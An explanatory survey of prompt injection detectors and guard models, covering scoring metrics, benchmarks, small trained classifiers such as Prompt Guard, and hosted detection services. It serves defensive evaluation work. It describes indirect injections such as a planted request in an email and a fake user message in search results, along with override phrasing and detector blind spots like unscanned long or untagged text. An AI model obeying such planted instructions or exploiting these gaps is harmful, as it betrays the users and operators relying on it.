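# Prompt injection detectors and guard models

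## What an injection detector does and how it is scored

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a language model's input so that the model follows their instructions instead of the developer's or user's. A prompt injection detector is a separate model or test that reads text before it reaches the language model and labels it as benign or as containing instructions an attacker planted. Many detectors are trained neural networks, ranging from small classifiers to full language models, and these are called guard models. The model whose input a detector screens is called the protected model.

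Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, and one from a caterer includes a sentence asking any AI assistant to end its summary with a limerick. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked. This is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrived in content the model was reading and not in the user's own message. The instruction could also have come from a web page or any other tool output, meaning the text that a tool returns to an agent (a model that acts by calling tools). In a direct injection, the user types something into the chat box to make the assistant drop its developer's rules. Later work takes the term "indirect prompt injection" from *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). A limerick is a nuisance at worst, but an injection could do more harm if the assistant can also send mail or pay invoices.

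Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the idea into notation. The user has a target task, which consists of an instruction *s* and some data *x*. The application joins the two and sends the model *s* ⊕ *x*, where ⊕ means "followed by". The attacker cannot touch *s*, but can replace *x* with altered data *x̃*, and the attack succeeds when the model's response to *s* ⊕ *x̃* accomplishes the attacker's injected task instead of the target task. A detector is then a function *h* that takes the data and returns 1 for compromised or 0 for clean. (For agents the word "instead" is a little strict, since an agent can run the attacker's errand and then finish the user's.)

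### One stream of tokens

The problem starts with the ⊕, because the model receives everything as a single run of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The caterer's sentence arrives in the same form as the user's request. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

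Developers mark the boundary between instructions and data with delimiters around the data or with labels that assign each stretch of text to a role. But these marks are only more tokens, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 using its built-in role separation, with the instruction in one role and the data in another. Their strongest attack still scored between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the user's task, on a scale where 1 means that the model answered just as if the attacker's task had been the only one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have since trained models to give less weight to instructions in data, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't strictly separate instructions from data.

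A rule of "never act on anything in the data" would not work either, because a user may tell an agent to pay the bill in an attached file or follow the setup steps on a web page. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, uses a test environment called AgentDyn. The environment includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason, and a guard has to let them through.

### Injections, jailbreaks and harmful content

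Injection detection is related to moderation, which checks whether content is harmful, and to jailbreak detection, which checks whether someone is trying to make a model perform a task it would normally refuse. An injection detector has to determine whose instruction the text contains. According to Liu and colleagues, a jailbreak keeps the same task and tries to overcome the model's refusal, while an injection replaces the task with a different one. The new task may be perfectly safe, like the limerick, which would pass any moderation filter.

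A request can also be harmful without containing an injection. AgentHarm, a test set that *StepGuard* also uses, consists of openly malicious requests to agents, such as fraud and harassment. These requests come from the user, so there is no injection to find. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran three home-made injection detection techniques on AgentHarm and reported that it was orthogonal to all three. The measurement is weak evidence because it comes from an independent developer's preprint about the developer's own software, but the result is what one would expect from the definitions.

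Products often merge the three anyway. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), Meta's Prompt Guard 1, a small open classifier, produces one probability for injection and another for jailbreak, and Meta adds the two to score indirect injection. Products probably merge the filters because all three sit at the same point in the pipeline and the attacks use similar phrasing. Several of the defenses that Liu and colleagues tested against injection, including a filter for improbable-looking text, also began as defenses against jailbreaks. One score may be enough for a customer who just wants bad text kept out, but it makes detectors harder to compare, because a merged product can do very well on jailbreaks and still let the caterer's email through.

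### The threshold and the two errors

Most detectors output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag a text if its score is above a threshold. Whoever deploys the detector can change the threshold. The invented figures below show one detector's results at three thresholds on 1,000 benign texts and 100 injected ones.

| Threshold | Benign texts flagged (of 1,000) | FPR | Injected texts flagged (of 100) | TPR | Injected texts missed |
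|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 10% | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 4% | 75 | 75% | 25 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 1% | 40 | 40% | 60 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the detector flags. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected texts that it flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, or one minus the TPR. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 removes nine in ten false alarms but lets through six times as many injections. The detector is the same in both rows, so a TPR means very little without its FPR. Over-defense is a false alarm that occurs because a benign text resembles an attack in wording, topic or format.

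Two summary numbers avoid the choice of threshold in different ways. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random injected text a higher score than a random benign one, so chance performance is 0.5. Plotting TPR against FPR for the three rows and joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.92. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of injections caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of benign texts are flagged, and for the same detector it is 40%. AUROC can look excellent despite this because it includes performance at every threshold, even unusable ones that would flag a third of a company's mail.

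Liu argues for the stricter number because a deployed detector processes far more benign text than injected text. Even in the invented table, where one text in eleven is an attack, more than half of the alarms at the 0.50 threshold are false, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer.

How an evaluator picks the threshold also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for their perplexity filters before testing, using a separate set of clean texts and flagging at most 1% of them. Liu chose it on the same benign texts used for the test, which somewhat inflates the detectors' scores, as the paper acknowledges. A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so Liu scored each text by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its first word.

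### Four benchmarks

The texts for such tables come largely from public benchmarks, and four of them recur throughout the research.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace where an agent handles email, banking, travel and Slack messages, and some of the data its tools return contains attacker text. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent took actions such as transferring money or sending an email. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of task combinations at over 900.

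*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions serving 250 attacker goals in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming answers. The model has no tools and only answers a question or writes a summary, so any effect of the attack appears in the text of its reply.

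*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 test cases. In each case, the agent receives a tool output that already contains the attacker's instruction, and the test checks whether the agent carries it out.

Liu and colleagues released the OpenPromptInjection platform with their definition. It uses each of seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, both as the user's task and as the attacker's, with five types of attack.

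On real benchmark text, lowering the FPR can reduce detection much more than in the invented table. Liu replayed AgentDojo's tool calls with and without the planted text, and labeled an output as injected if it differed between the two runs. On the resulting 585 benign and 432 injected outputs, PIGuard, a widely used small classifier, caught about 73% of injections at its default threshold, with an FPR of 20%. When the threshold was set to give a 1% FPR, it caught 2.1%.

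### Catching a text and stopping an attack

AgentDojo, BIPIA and InjecAgent measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that make the protected model do what the attacker wants. They were not designed to score detectors, and ASR differs from the share of injected texts that a detector misses.

Many injected texts fail even without a detector. The GPT-4 agent that Zhan and colleagues tested followed 24% of the injections, or 47% when a stock override phrase preceded them. Across the 25 models that Yi and colleagues tested, the average ASR was about 12%. Wording alone can have a large effect. Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same attacker goals in four different wordings, and the ASR ranged from under 4% to almost 58%. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the rates for current models will differ, but a TPR still counts catching a text that would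 have failed the same as catching one that would have worked.

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) shows how the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the detector's false negative rate (FNR). Its evaluation runs the detector first, attacks the model only with the texts that the detector passed, and divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of samples. The ASR with a detector in place therefore equals the FNR multiplied by the success rate of the missed texts.

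In the bottom row of the invented table, the detector misses 60 of 100 injections, so its TPR is 40%. Its effect on the ASR depends on how many of the missed injections would have worked on the undefended model. If 25 of the 100 would have worked, the ASR without the detector is 25%. If the detector catches 40% of those 25 too, 15 get through and the ASR falls to 15%. If it misses all 25, the ASR stays at 25%, and if it catches all 25, the ASR falls to zero.

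A detector can miss attacks that work. One method that Liu and colleagues tested, known-answer detection, asks a model to repeat a secret string while it reads the suspect text, and flags the text if the model's reply omits the string. When the user's task was grammar correction and the attacker's was sentiment analysis, the method missed 76% of the texts from one attack type. On those missed texts, the model performed the attacker's task with 92% accuracy.

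A low ASR can mislead in the other direction, since an agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked. Debenedetti and colleagues attached a small classifier to a GPT-4o agent and aborted the run whenever it flagged a tool output. The ASR fell from about 58% to 8%, but the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's task also fell, from 50% to 21%. Liu and colleagues note that detection without a way to recover the clean data amounts to denial of service, which would satisfy some attackers. Agent evaluations therefore tend to report task completion alongside ASR, as *StepGuard* does.

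ASRs from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. AgentDojo checks the state of the accounts, BIPIA partly uses another language model to judge the reply, and the InjecAgent figures above exclude malformed agent outputs.

### What gives an injection away

People who build detectors disagree about what to look for, and there are four main views.

Some detectors look for wording typical of injections, on the assumption that a classifier trained on enough examples will recognize new ones. Small open models such as PIGuard work this way, and so, broadly, do the commercial detection services. Other detectors look for conflict with the user's task. The caterer's sentence is suspicious because it asks for verse when the user asked for a summary, and a language model that sees both the request and the email can detect the mismatch. A third group tests what the text does. Known-answer detection,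 for example, runs the text past a model and checks whether it disrupts a task with a known outcome. A fourth group examines the protected model's internals. If the model has begun to treat data as an instruction, this may show in its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads) or its attention (how strongly it draws on each earlier token). A small classifier trained on the activations, called a probe, can detect the change.

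Skeptics doubt that any of these detectors can be relied on for much. The NCSC counts detection among several attempts to overlay a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that has none. It thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. SQL injection is an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query. On this view, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past the filter, so it is safer to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. Some of the people who measure detectors come close to agreeing. Liu ranked fifteen detectors and recommends using one as a filter alongside system-level defenses, not as a replacement for them.

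Five questions divide these camps, and each is open to evidence:

1. Do detectors work on text unlike their training data?
2. Can false alarms be kept low enough for people to leave the detector switched on?
3. Do detectors still catch an instruction that the attacker has disguised or translated?
4. Do they hold against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the particular defense in use?
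5. What does a detector add in a deployed system that already has other protections?

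## The case for small trained classifiers

People who favor small classifiers point out that attackers repeat themselves. Many injections tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, give it a new role, or imitate the markers that separate parts of a prompt. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call such techniques "explicit, repetitive, and pattern-rich" in *LlamaFirewall*, which describes a security toolkit that Meta uses in production. A classifier trained on thousands of examples should also recognize new variants, even ones that match no banned phrase exactly. The researchers make this claim about open attempts to override a model's instructions, and they acknowledge that an injection that merely states a new goal has less regular wording.

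Small classifiers also cost little to add and run. They run in front of the protected model, so developers don't need to retrain that model or have access to its weights. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens on the company's servers, so screening a million emails of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80. Some developers can't send text to anyone else's servers. Dingeto's *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier* describes a detector for agents that had to stay under 50 megabytes, classify each tool result in under 30 milliseconds and send no user data to an outside service. Those limits rule out most language models.

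Supporters of this view claim only that a classifier stops some attackers. In *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the model card (the documentation published with a model) for its first injection classifier, Meta argues that less motivated attackers fall back on common techniques that are easy to detect. Any other attack has to get past both the classifier and the protected model. Meta also reports that the elaborate prompts that defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier for the classifier to catch. It concedes that attackers can use the openly released classifier to construct texts that mislead it.

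### From text to score

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and puts a special marker token in front. The classifier then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary.

The vectors then pass through an encoder, a stack of layers that repeatedly updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. An encoder can use the text on both sides of a token, whereas a chat model can use only the text before it, because it generates text from left to right. Later encoders such as DeBERTa and ModernBERT are based on BERT, which Google released in 2018. Microsoft's DeBERTa handles a token's meaning and position separately, and the more recent ModernBERT accepts longer texts. All three are already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so the developer of a detector only has to adapt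 one, which takes far fewer examples than training from scratch.

After the last layer, the vector of the marker token serves as a summary of the whole text. A classification head turns this vector, *h*, into one number per label, called a logit, by computing *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned weights. With two labels, the softmax function converts the logits into a probability:

p(injection) = e^z(injection) / (e^z(injection) + e^z(benign))

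If the logits are 3 for injection and 1 for benign, the score is about 0.88, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the text.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(correct label). The loss is about 0.13 if the text in the example really is an injection and about 2.13 if it is benign, so a confident mistake leads to a much larger correction. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) gives a full recipe for one such classifier, built on DeBERTa with 184 million parameters. Training makes six passes through 76,204 examples in batches of 32. The classifier has 22 labels instead of two, and an error on an indirect injection counts four times as much as an error on a benign text, presumably because the data contains few indirect injections.

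The classifier needs only one pass to produce its score. On a consumer graphics card, Addagada measured 11.6 milliseconds for a classifier on a text of up to 256 tokens, against 387 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model with 8 billion parameters. Prismor's *gemma4 prompt injection classifier* lists 8.6 milliseconds per text for a DeBERTa classifier from the security company Protect AI and 60.8 for Prismor's own detector, a generative model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model was faster in both comparisons, as expected from the sizes, though both sets of figures come from developers comparing their own products with others.

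### Texts longer than the window

Most of these classifiers can read only 512 tokens at once, roughly a page of English, but a web page or long email thread can be many times longer. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The usual way to combine the results is to take the highest segment score, as Liu did when testing Meta's classifiers. An average would let an attacker hide one injected sentence among pages of harmless text.

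Taking the highest segment score produces more false positives on long documents, because each segment is another chance to cross the threshold. If each segment of a benign document had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a ten-segment document would have a 9.6% chance. Segments of the same document resemble each other, so the real figure will differ, but a false positive rate measured on short texts will usually understate the rate on long ones.

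A cut can also split an injected instruction between two segments. Sheltron, a small classifier for agents, avoids this with overlapping windows. Each window holds 1,024 tokens and starts 768 tokens after the previous one, so neighboring windows share 256 tokens. Any instruction shorter than about 256 tokens appears whole in at least one window.

Other developers discard part of long texts. Addagada's classifier ignores everything after token 256, so an instruction at the bottom of a long email never reaches it. *bert-tiny-injection-detector*, which has 4.4 million parameters and runs within 128 megabytes of memory, keeps the beginning and end of any text longer than 128 tokens and drops the middle. Newer encoders accept longer texts. GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1* takes up to 8,192 tokens, although the company recommends 2,048 for real-time detection.

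### From rules to trained classifiers

Early open-source tools relied on several techniques at once, most of which involved no training on injections. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compared three of these tools: Rebuff, Vigil and LLM Guard. Rebuff and Vigil both check for known patterns, Rebuff with hand-written heuristics and Vigil with YARA rules, a format that malware analysts developed for describing suspicious files. Both also convert the prompt into a vector and measure its distance from stored vectors of known attacks, which can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. Both can add a canary word, a secret string, to the developer's instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in the model's reply. Rebuff also asks an OpenAI model whether the prompt looks like an attack. Vigil also uses a trained classifier, and LLM Guard's injection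 scanner uses only a trained classifier.

Gakh and Bahsi built a chat application for documents and attacked it with 11,000 prompts designed to make the model reveal its developer's instructions. They kept only prompts that reliably worked. The canary checks in both Rebuff and Vigil were ineffective. With each tool at its best settings, Vigil was best where false alarms had to be rare, and Rebuff was best for average needs. The test covered only direct injections with a single goal, so it provides little evidence about poisoned emails or web pages.

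People have to keep adding to rules and stored examples, whereas a classifier might generalize from the examples it already has. The German AI company deepset released an early one, which labels any text LEGIT or INJECTION without using further context, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Deepset*. Mozilla.ai's *Jasper* describes two classifiers from another developer, JasperLS, one built on a German encoder and the other on an English DeBERTa. These models tended to flag too much. Liu left deepset's classifier out of the main comparison because it flagged every benign passage from software README files.

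Protect AI released its first DeBERTa classifier in 2023 and two successors, with 184 million and 142 million parameters, in 2024. The first model's metadata, copied in Mixpeek's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, lists No Robots and UltraChat among the training sets. These collections of ordinary chatbot requests and conversations are sensible benign examples for a detector that screens what users type, but they look nothing like a calendar entry or a database record.

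### Prompt Guard 1 and 2

Meta's first Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, was designed to treat users' messages and third-party content differently. Of its three labels, "jailbreak" covers text that explicitly tries to override the model's instructions or safety training. "Injection" covers out-of-place commands or any instructions addressed to a language model, such as an aside on a web page asking the model to recommend one product over others. Meta suggested filtering third-party content for both, but users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users need freedom in how they phrase requests.

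Prompt Guard 1 builds on mDeBERTa, the multilingual version of DeBERTa. The 86M in its full name refers to the 86 million parameters in its encoder layers. The embedding table adds another 192 million because its multilingual vocabulary is large, but looking up a token takes little computation, so the table mostly adds to memory use. Meta trained the classifier on public sets of benign web text, user prompts and attacks, along with synthetic injections and attacks that its testers had found against earlier versions.

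Meta reported that Prompt Guard 1 caught 99.5% of injections, with a false positive rate of 0.8%, on test data from the same sources as its training data. It caught 71.4% of the indirect injections in CyberSecEval, a separate Meta test set, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. Meta warned that the first result did not reflect performance on new uses.

Prompt Guard 2 followed in April 2025 and dropped the injection label. Meta explains in the new model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, that it had found the objective "too broad to be useful" in practice. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, the classifier raised too many false alarms because it lacked information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. The new version has two labels, benign and malicious, and a text counts as malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta still describes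 it as a detector of both injections and jailbreaks, but the new definition excludes some text that the old injection label covered. The caterer's request for a limerick, for example, would have fallen under the old label as an out-of-place instruction, but is now benign unless it also tells the assistant to set its instructions aside.

Meta also changed the training objective. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the logits apart even on texts the classifier already gets right. If a benign text has logits of 3 for benign and 0 for injection, the loss is about 0.05, and raising the benign logit to 10 reduces it to almost nothing. The classifier can raise that logit by memorizing quirks of the benign training texts, and an unfamiliar benign text that lacks those quirks may then look like an attack.

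To discourage this, Meta added a penalty based on energy, a quantity from earlier research on recognizing unfamiliar inputs. In its standard form, energy is −log(e^z(injection) + e^z(benign)), which is about −3 for the first pair of logits and −10 for the second. The penalty applies to benign texts with large negative energy, so it cancels some of the reward for extreme confidence. Meta describes its modified version in words but doesn't give the exact formula.

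The table shows Meta's own results. The first three columns come from a private benchmark of jailbreak techniques, built from sources that Meta did not use in training. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo attacks that each classifier prevented when its threshold was set at the level that reduced the agent's task completion by 3%.

| Classifier | AUROC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | AUROC, multilingual | Time for 512 tokens | AgentDojo attacks prevented |
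|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms | 78.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% FPR. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5%. (Its AUROC is 0.998 in the model card but 0.98 in the paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues.) Meta credits the new loss function for the improvement. That may be right, but Meta also expanded the training data and narrowed the definition of an attack, and it doesn't report a test that separates these changes. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model does worse in languages other than English because its encoder, a version of DeBERTa with 22 million parameters outside the embedding table, had no multilingual training.

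The AgentDojo figures come from recorded runs by ten language models. If a classifier flagged a run where an attack had succeeded, Meta counted the attack as prevented. If it flagged a successful run that contained no attack, Meta counted the task as failed. In the main results of *LlamaFirewall*, the larger Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task completion fell from 47.7% to 47.0%. On the model card, Protect AI's classifier prevented 22.2% of attacks at a 3% loss in task completion, and deepset's prevented 13.5%. However, every recorded attack used the same template, which presents the attacker's request as an important message. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow class of attack and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

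Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2*, an outside evaluation, reports that the classifier caught 97% of attacks drawn from Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password. On deepset's injection dataset, its F1 score was only 0.24. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The score is probably low because many texts deepset labeled as injections don't explicitly override anything, so Prompt Guard 2, with its narrower definition, is designed to let them through.

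### Classifiers trained for agents

Several detectors released in 2026 look for instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, which Prompt Guard 2 did not target. Their developers think a classifier can learn to spot an instruction that doesn't belong if it is trained on enough ordinary tool output.

Horizon-Labs trained a 308-million-parameter classifier that reads 2,048 tokens at once. Its training data included five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Horizon-Labs published the script that assembles the training data, so Liu was able to search those five datasets for AgentDojo's attack templates and found none. The classifier still ranked first on both agent benchmarks in Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors.

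Wolf Defender, from the security company Patronus Protect, has the same size and window and builds on mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT. According to the *Model Card for Wolf-Defender*, the company trained it on about 50,000 examples, or 5% of the data it holds. The examples include tool calls and submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant. The company inserted injections at random positions in long texts, translated examples into four languages, and added disguises such as odd spacing and encoded text. It also disguised benign examples, so the classifier would not learn to treat strange formatting as proof of an attack. To counter the bias toward trigger words that *PIGuard* documents in earlier guard models, it included benign texts that resemble attacks, such as documentation about prompt injection.

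Patronus Protect reports an F1 of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 3.9% for Wolf Defender across its benchmarks. The model's listed training files include NotInject, a set of benign prompts full of attack-like words that researchers use to measure false alarms. A good result on NotInject would therefore be weak evidence that Wolf Defender handles new text well.

Sheltron's classifier is much smaller, at 68 million parameters, but the bigger difference is its input. The application puts tokens before each stretch of text to mark the text's role, trust level, and source, such as a user message or a tool result. To prevent an attacker from forging these labels by typing the same characters, the application in Sheltron's sample code replaces any of these reserved tokens in the scanned text with a token meaning "unknown".

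When Liu labeled the source of AgentDojo's clean outputs as tool results instead of the generic "other", the share that Sheltron flagged fell from 28.6% to 10.6%. The classifier returns 22 numbers instead of one or two. The first is a calibrated probability of an attack, and the others estimate how the attack arrived, its goal (such as stealing data) and which techniques it uses. These estimates could help a security team investigate an alarm. Sheltron's reported F1 is 0.990 on its internal test set and 0.962 on a mixture of public ones.

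Scores that developers publish for competing products need even more caution than scores for their own. Addagada reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, while Liu found that it flagged no more than 0.6% of clean AgentDojo outputs. The texts are different, but a gap that wide may also come from differences in how Addagada and Liu ran the model.

### The same words in two settings

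A classifier that receives only the text has to give the same text the same score every time, even if its training data is perfect. Setup steps in a shared file are the task if the user asked the agent to follow them, but they may be an attack if the user asked only for a summary. Any threshold low enough to block the steps in the second case also blocks them in the first. More training examples don't help, because if such a text is hostile in 30% of its appearances, the score that minimizes cross-entropy loss is 0.3 every time.

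Meta's first Prompt Guard model card warns that the same prompt can be benign or malicious depending on the application, and recommends training the classifier further on each application's own data. That can work for a search assistant that should never follow instructions from a web page. Prompt Guard 1's stricter filter for third-party content was built for such settings, where no legitimate text in the data looks like a prompt. Further training works less well for a general agent, because a user may sometimes want a file summarized and at other times want its instructions carried out.

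The wording of an injected instruction may reveal little about whether it is an attack. In one of Meta's own agent tests, the agent receives its user's messages through a tool, so a tool output can legitimately contain instructions. The user asks for some Halloween items, but the attacker has planted a line in the product search results that reads like a user changing their mind and asking to see a list of saved apartments. The agent takes this as a new request from the user and fetches the list. The same line would have been an ordinary message if the user had sent it. Chennabasappa and colleagues leave such cases to a separate check, in which a larger language model compares the agent's actions with the user's goal.

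Giving a small classifier the user's request as well had mixed results when Liu tried it with Sheltron, whose input has room for a trusted segment containing the user's goal. On AgentDojo, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of injections caught at a 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the FPR on clean outputs rose from 10.6% to 26.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the segment, so the classifier's training may not have covered it.

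## The case for commercial detection services

Several cloud and security companies run injection detectors as hosted services. A customer's application sends text to the provider's servers and gets a verdict back. Examples include Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Lakera Guard, and Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps, formerly called Firewall for AI. Check Point, a large network security company, bought Lakera in September 2025 and now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails.

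Vendors argue that a downloaded classifier goes out of date because its weights are fixed at release while attackers keep finding new methods. A company with many customers can collect new attacks and retrain its detector, and every customer gets the improved version without doing any work. It can also afford to cover more languages and file types. And because the weights stay on the company's servers, attackers can't study them to find text the detector misses, as Meta concedes they can with Prompt Guard.

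A service may also have information that the text doesn't contain. Cloudflare's customers, for example, can choose to block only requests that look like injections and seem to come from bots.

### What the customer sends and gets back

The table summarizes the companies' own documentation: Microsoft's pages on Prompt Shields, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Amazon's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* and Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*.

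| Service | Text screened for injection | Result | What the customer can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | User prompts and documents; tool outputs in preview | True or false | Label only, or block |
| Model Armor | Prompts, responses and files; images in preview | Which filters the text triggered | Three confidence levels; log only, or block |
| Bedrock Guardrails | User prompts | A block message, or details of the detection | Strength (none, low, medium or high); detect only, or block |
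| Lakera Guard | Latest exchange, including tool calls and tool outputs | True or false, with optional confidence levels | Four sensitivity levels; detect only, or enforce |
| AI Security for Apps | Incoming web requests | Score from 1 to 99 (low means a likely attack) | Any threshold; the customer writes the rule |

Two of the five services, those from AWS and Cloudflare, offer little protection against an indirect injection such as the caterer's email. AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts. According to its page *AI Security for Apps*, Cloudflare scans only an application's incoming requests in JSON, a common data format, so it would not check an email that the assistant fetches after the user's request has arrived.

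Microsoft and Check Point both have a separate category for tool outputs. Microsoft's check works only for agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. If a developer assigns a guardrail (a set of checks) to an agent, it fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so any check included only in the model's guardrail is off for that agent.

The companies also disagree about what an attack is. Microsoft's example of a document attack is a line that tells the model to publish a false notice on the company blog and doesn't mention earlier instructions. In *Prompt Defense*, Check Point says it flags only text that tries to manipulate or override the model's instructions or safety training, and not, for example, a plain request for a joke. The caterer's limerick may well fall outside that definition, as it may with Prompt Guard 2.

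Hosted detectors also face the problem described in the previous section, that the same words can be harmless in one setting and hostile in another. Model Armor checks each prompt or response on its own and keeps no conversation history, so it can't compare a tool output with what the user asked for earlier. Lakera Guard accepts the earlier messages as context. It treats the developer's instructions as trusted and tool outputs as untrusted, and it has a separate detector for dangerous actions outside the agent's mandate.

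### Thresholds and defaults

Prompt Shields returns no score, so a customer can't accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false positives. An evaluator can measure only a single pair of TPR and FPR, not AUROC or TPR at 1% FPR. Microsoft advises customers who get too many false positives to label texts instead of blocking them, but its guardrails for agents don't offer the label-only setting.

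The other companies let customers choose, and their starting points differ. Google recommends medium confidence for injection, or high confidence in applications such as Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. Cloudflare suggests logging every request that scores below 40 before blocking anything. Check Point's *Policies* describes four levels from L1, "lenient", to L4, "paranoid". The default policy uses L4, and Check Point warns that it will probably flag too much for production use.

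Check Point reports that customers typically see a false positive rate below 0.5%, but only at production scale and after its engineers have calibrated the detector on the customer's data. It says results from a small or untuned setup are not representative. That may be true, but it makes the figure hard for an outsider to check by buying access and running a quick test.

### Text that goes unchecked

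A hosted service can miss an attack because it never scanned the text. Cloudflare gives requests it did not score a special score of 100. Low scores mean danger, so a rule that blocks everything below 20 lets those requests through. With two of the basic operations for calling a model on Bedrock, AWS screens only text that the developer puts between tags. If there are no tags, it doesn't filter prompt attacks.

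AWS uses the tags because a developer's own instructions to a model look much like an attack. A typical system prompt opens by giving the model a role, and so do many injections. Check Point warns of the same problem and asks customers to send their system prompts separately so that the detector doesn't flag them.

Length limits create another gap. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for up to five documents combined. Each limit is about 2,500 tokens at Google's estimate of four characters per token. TrueFoundry, whose software connects applications to Prompt Shields, warns that longer prompts fail unless the application splits them.

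According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Model Armor's limit rose from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026. The current limit is 128 times the 512 tokens that most small classifiers read at once. If a text exceeds the limit and Model Armor finds nothing malicious, the result is "skipped" rather than "clean". Model Armor also skips any file over 4 megabytes. An application that blocks only on a match will let skipped content through.

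### Learning from new attacks

Lakera claims to analyze more than 100,000 new attacks a day, far more than any single customer could collect. However, it says these attacks come from its research platform and its password game, Gandalf, not from customers' traffic. Gandalf players mostly type direct injections, so the collection may contain relatively few attacks that resemble instructions hidden in an invoice or calendar entry.

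Google has given up much of the advantage of seeing customers' traffic in exchange for privacy. Google says Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it immediately, unless the customer turns on logging. Check Point offers to fine-tune its detectors on a customer's data, which helps that customer but is different from learning from all customers' data.

The vendors document their updates better. Check Point promises daily updates in *AI Guardrails*. Google's release notes list six improvements to the injection filter between March 2025 and May 2026, some only in certain regions. The notes give no detection rate or false positive rate for any of the six, so customers have to trust that the filter improved or measure it themselves.

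An automatic update can also cause trouble, because a threshold that worked well with one version may flag different benign texts with the next. Google now lets customers choose a filter version, but only for a limited time. Version 3 appeared in May 2026 and became the stable version in most regions in September. Versions 1 and 2 will retire in those regions on December 17.

AWS leaves the change to the customer. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes an older Classic tier and a newer Standard tier, and existing customers have to switch themselves. In *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS reports that its Standard filter for prompt attacks improves recall (another name for TPR) by 30% and balanced accuracy by 16%, with a lower FPR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of benign texts that the detector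 lets through:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

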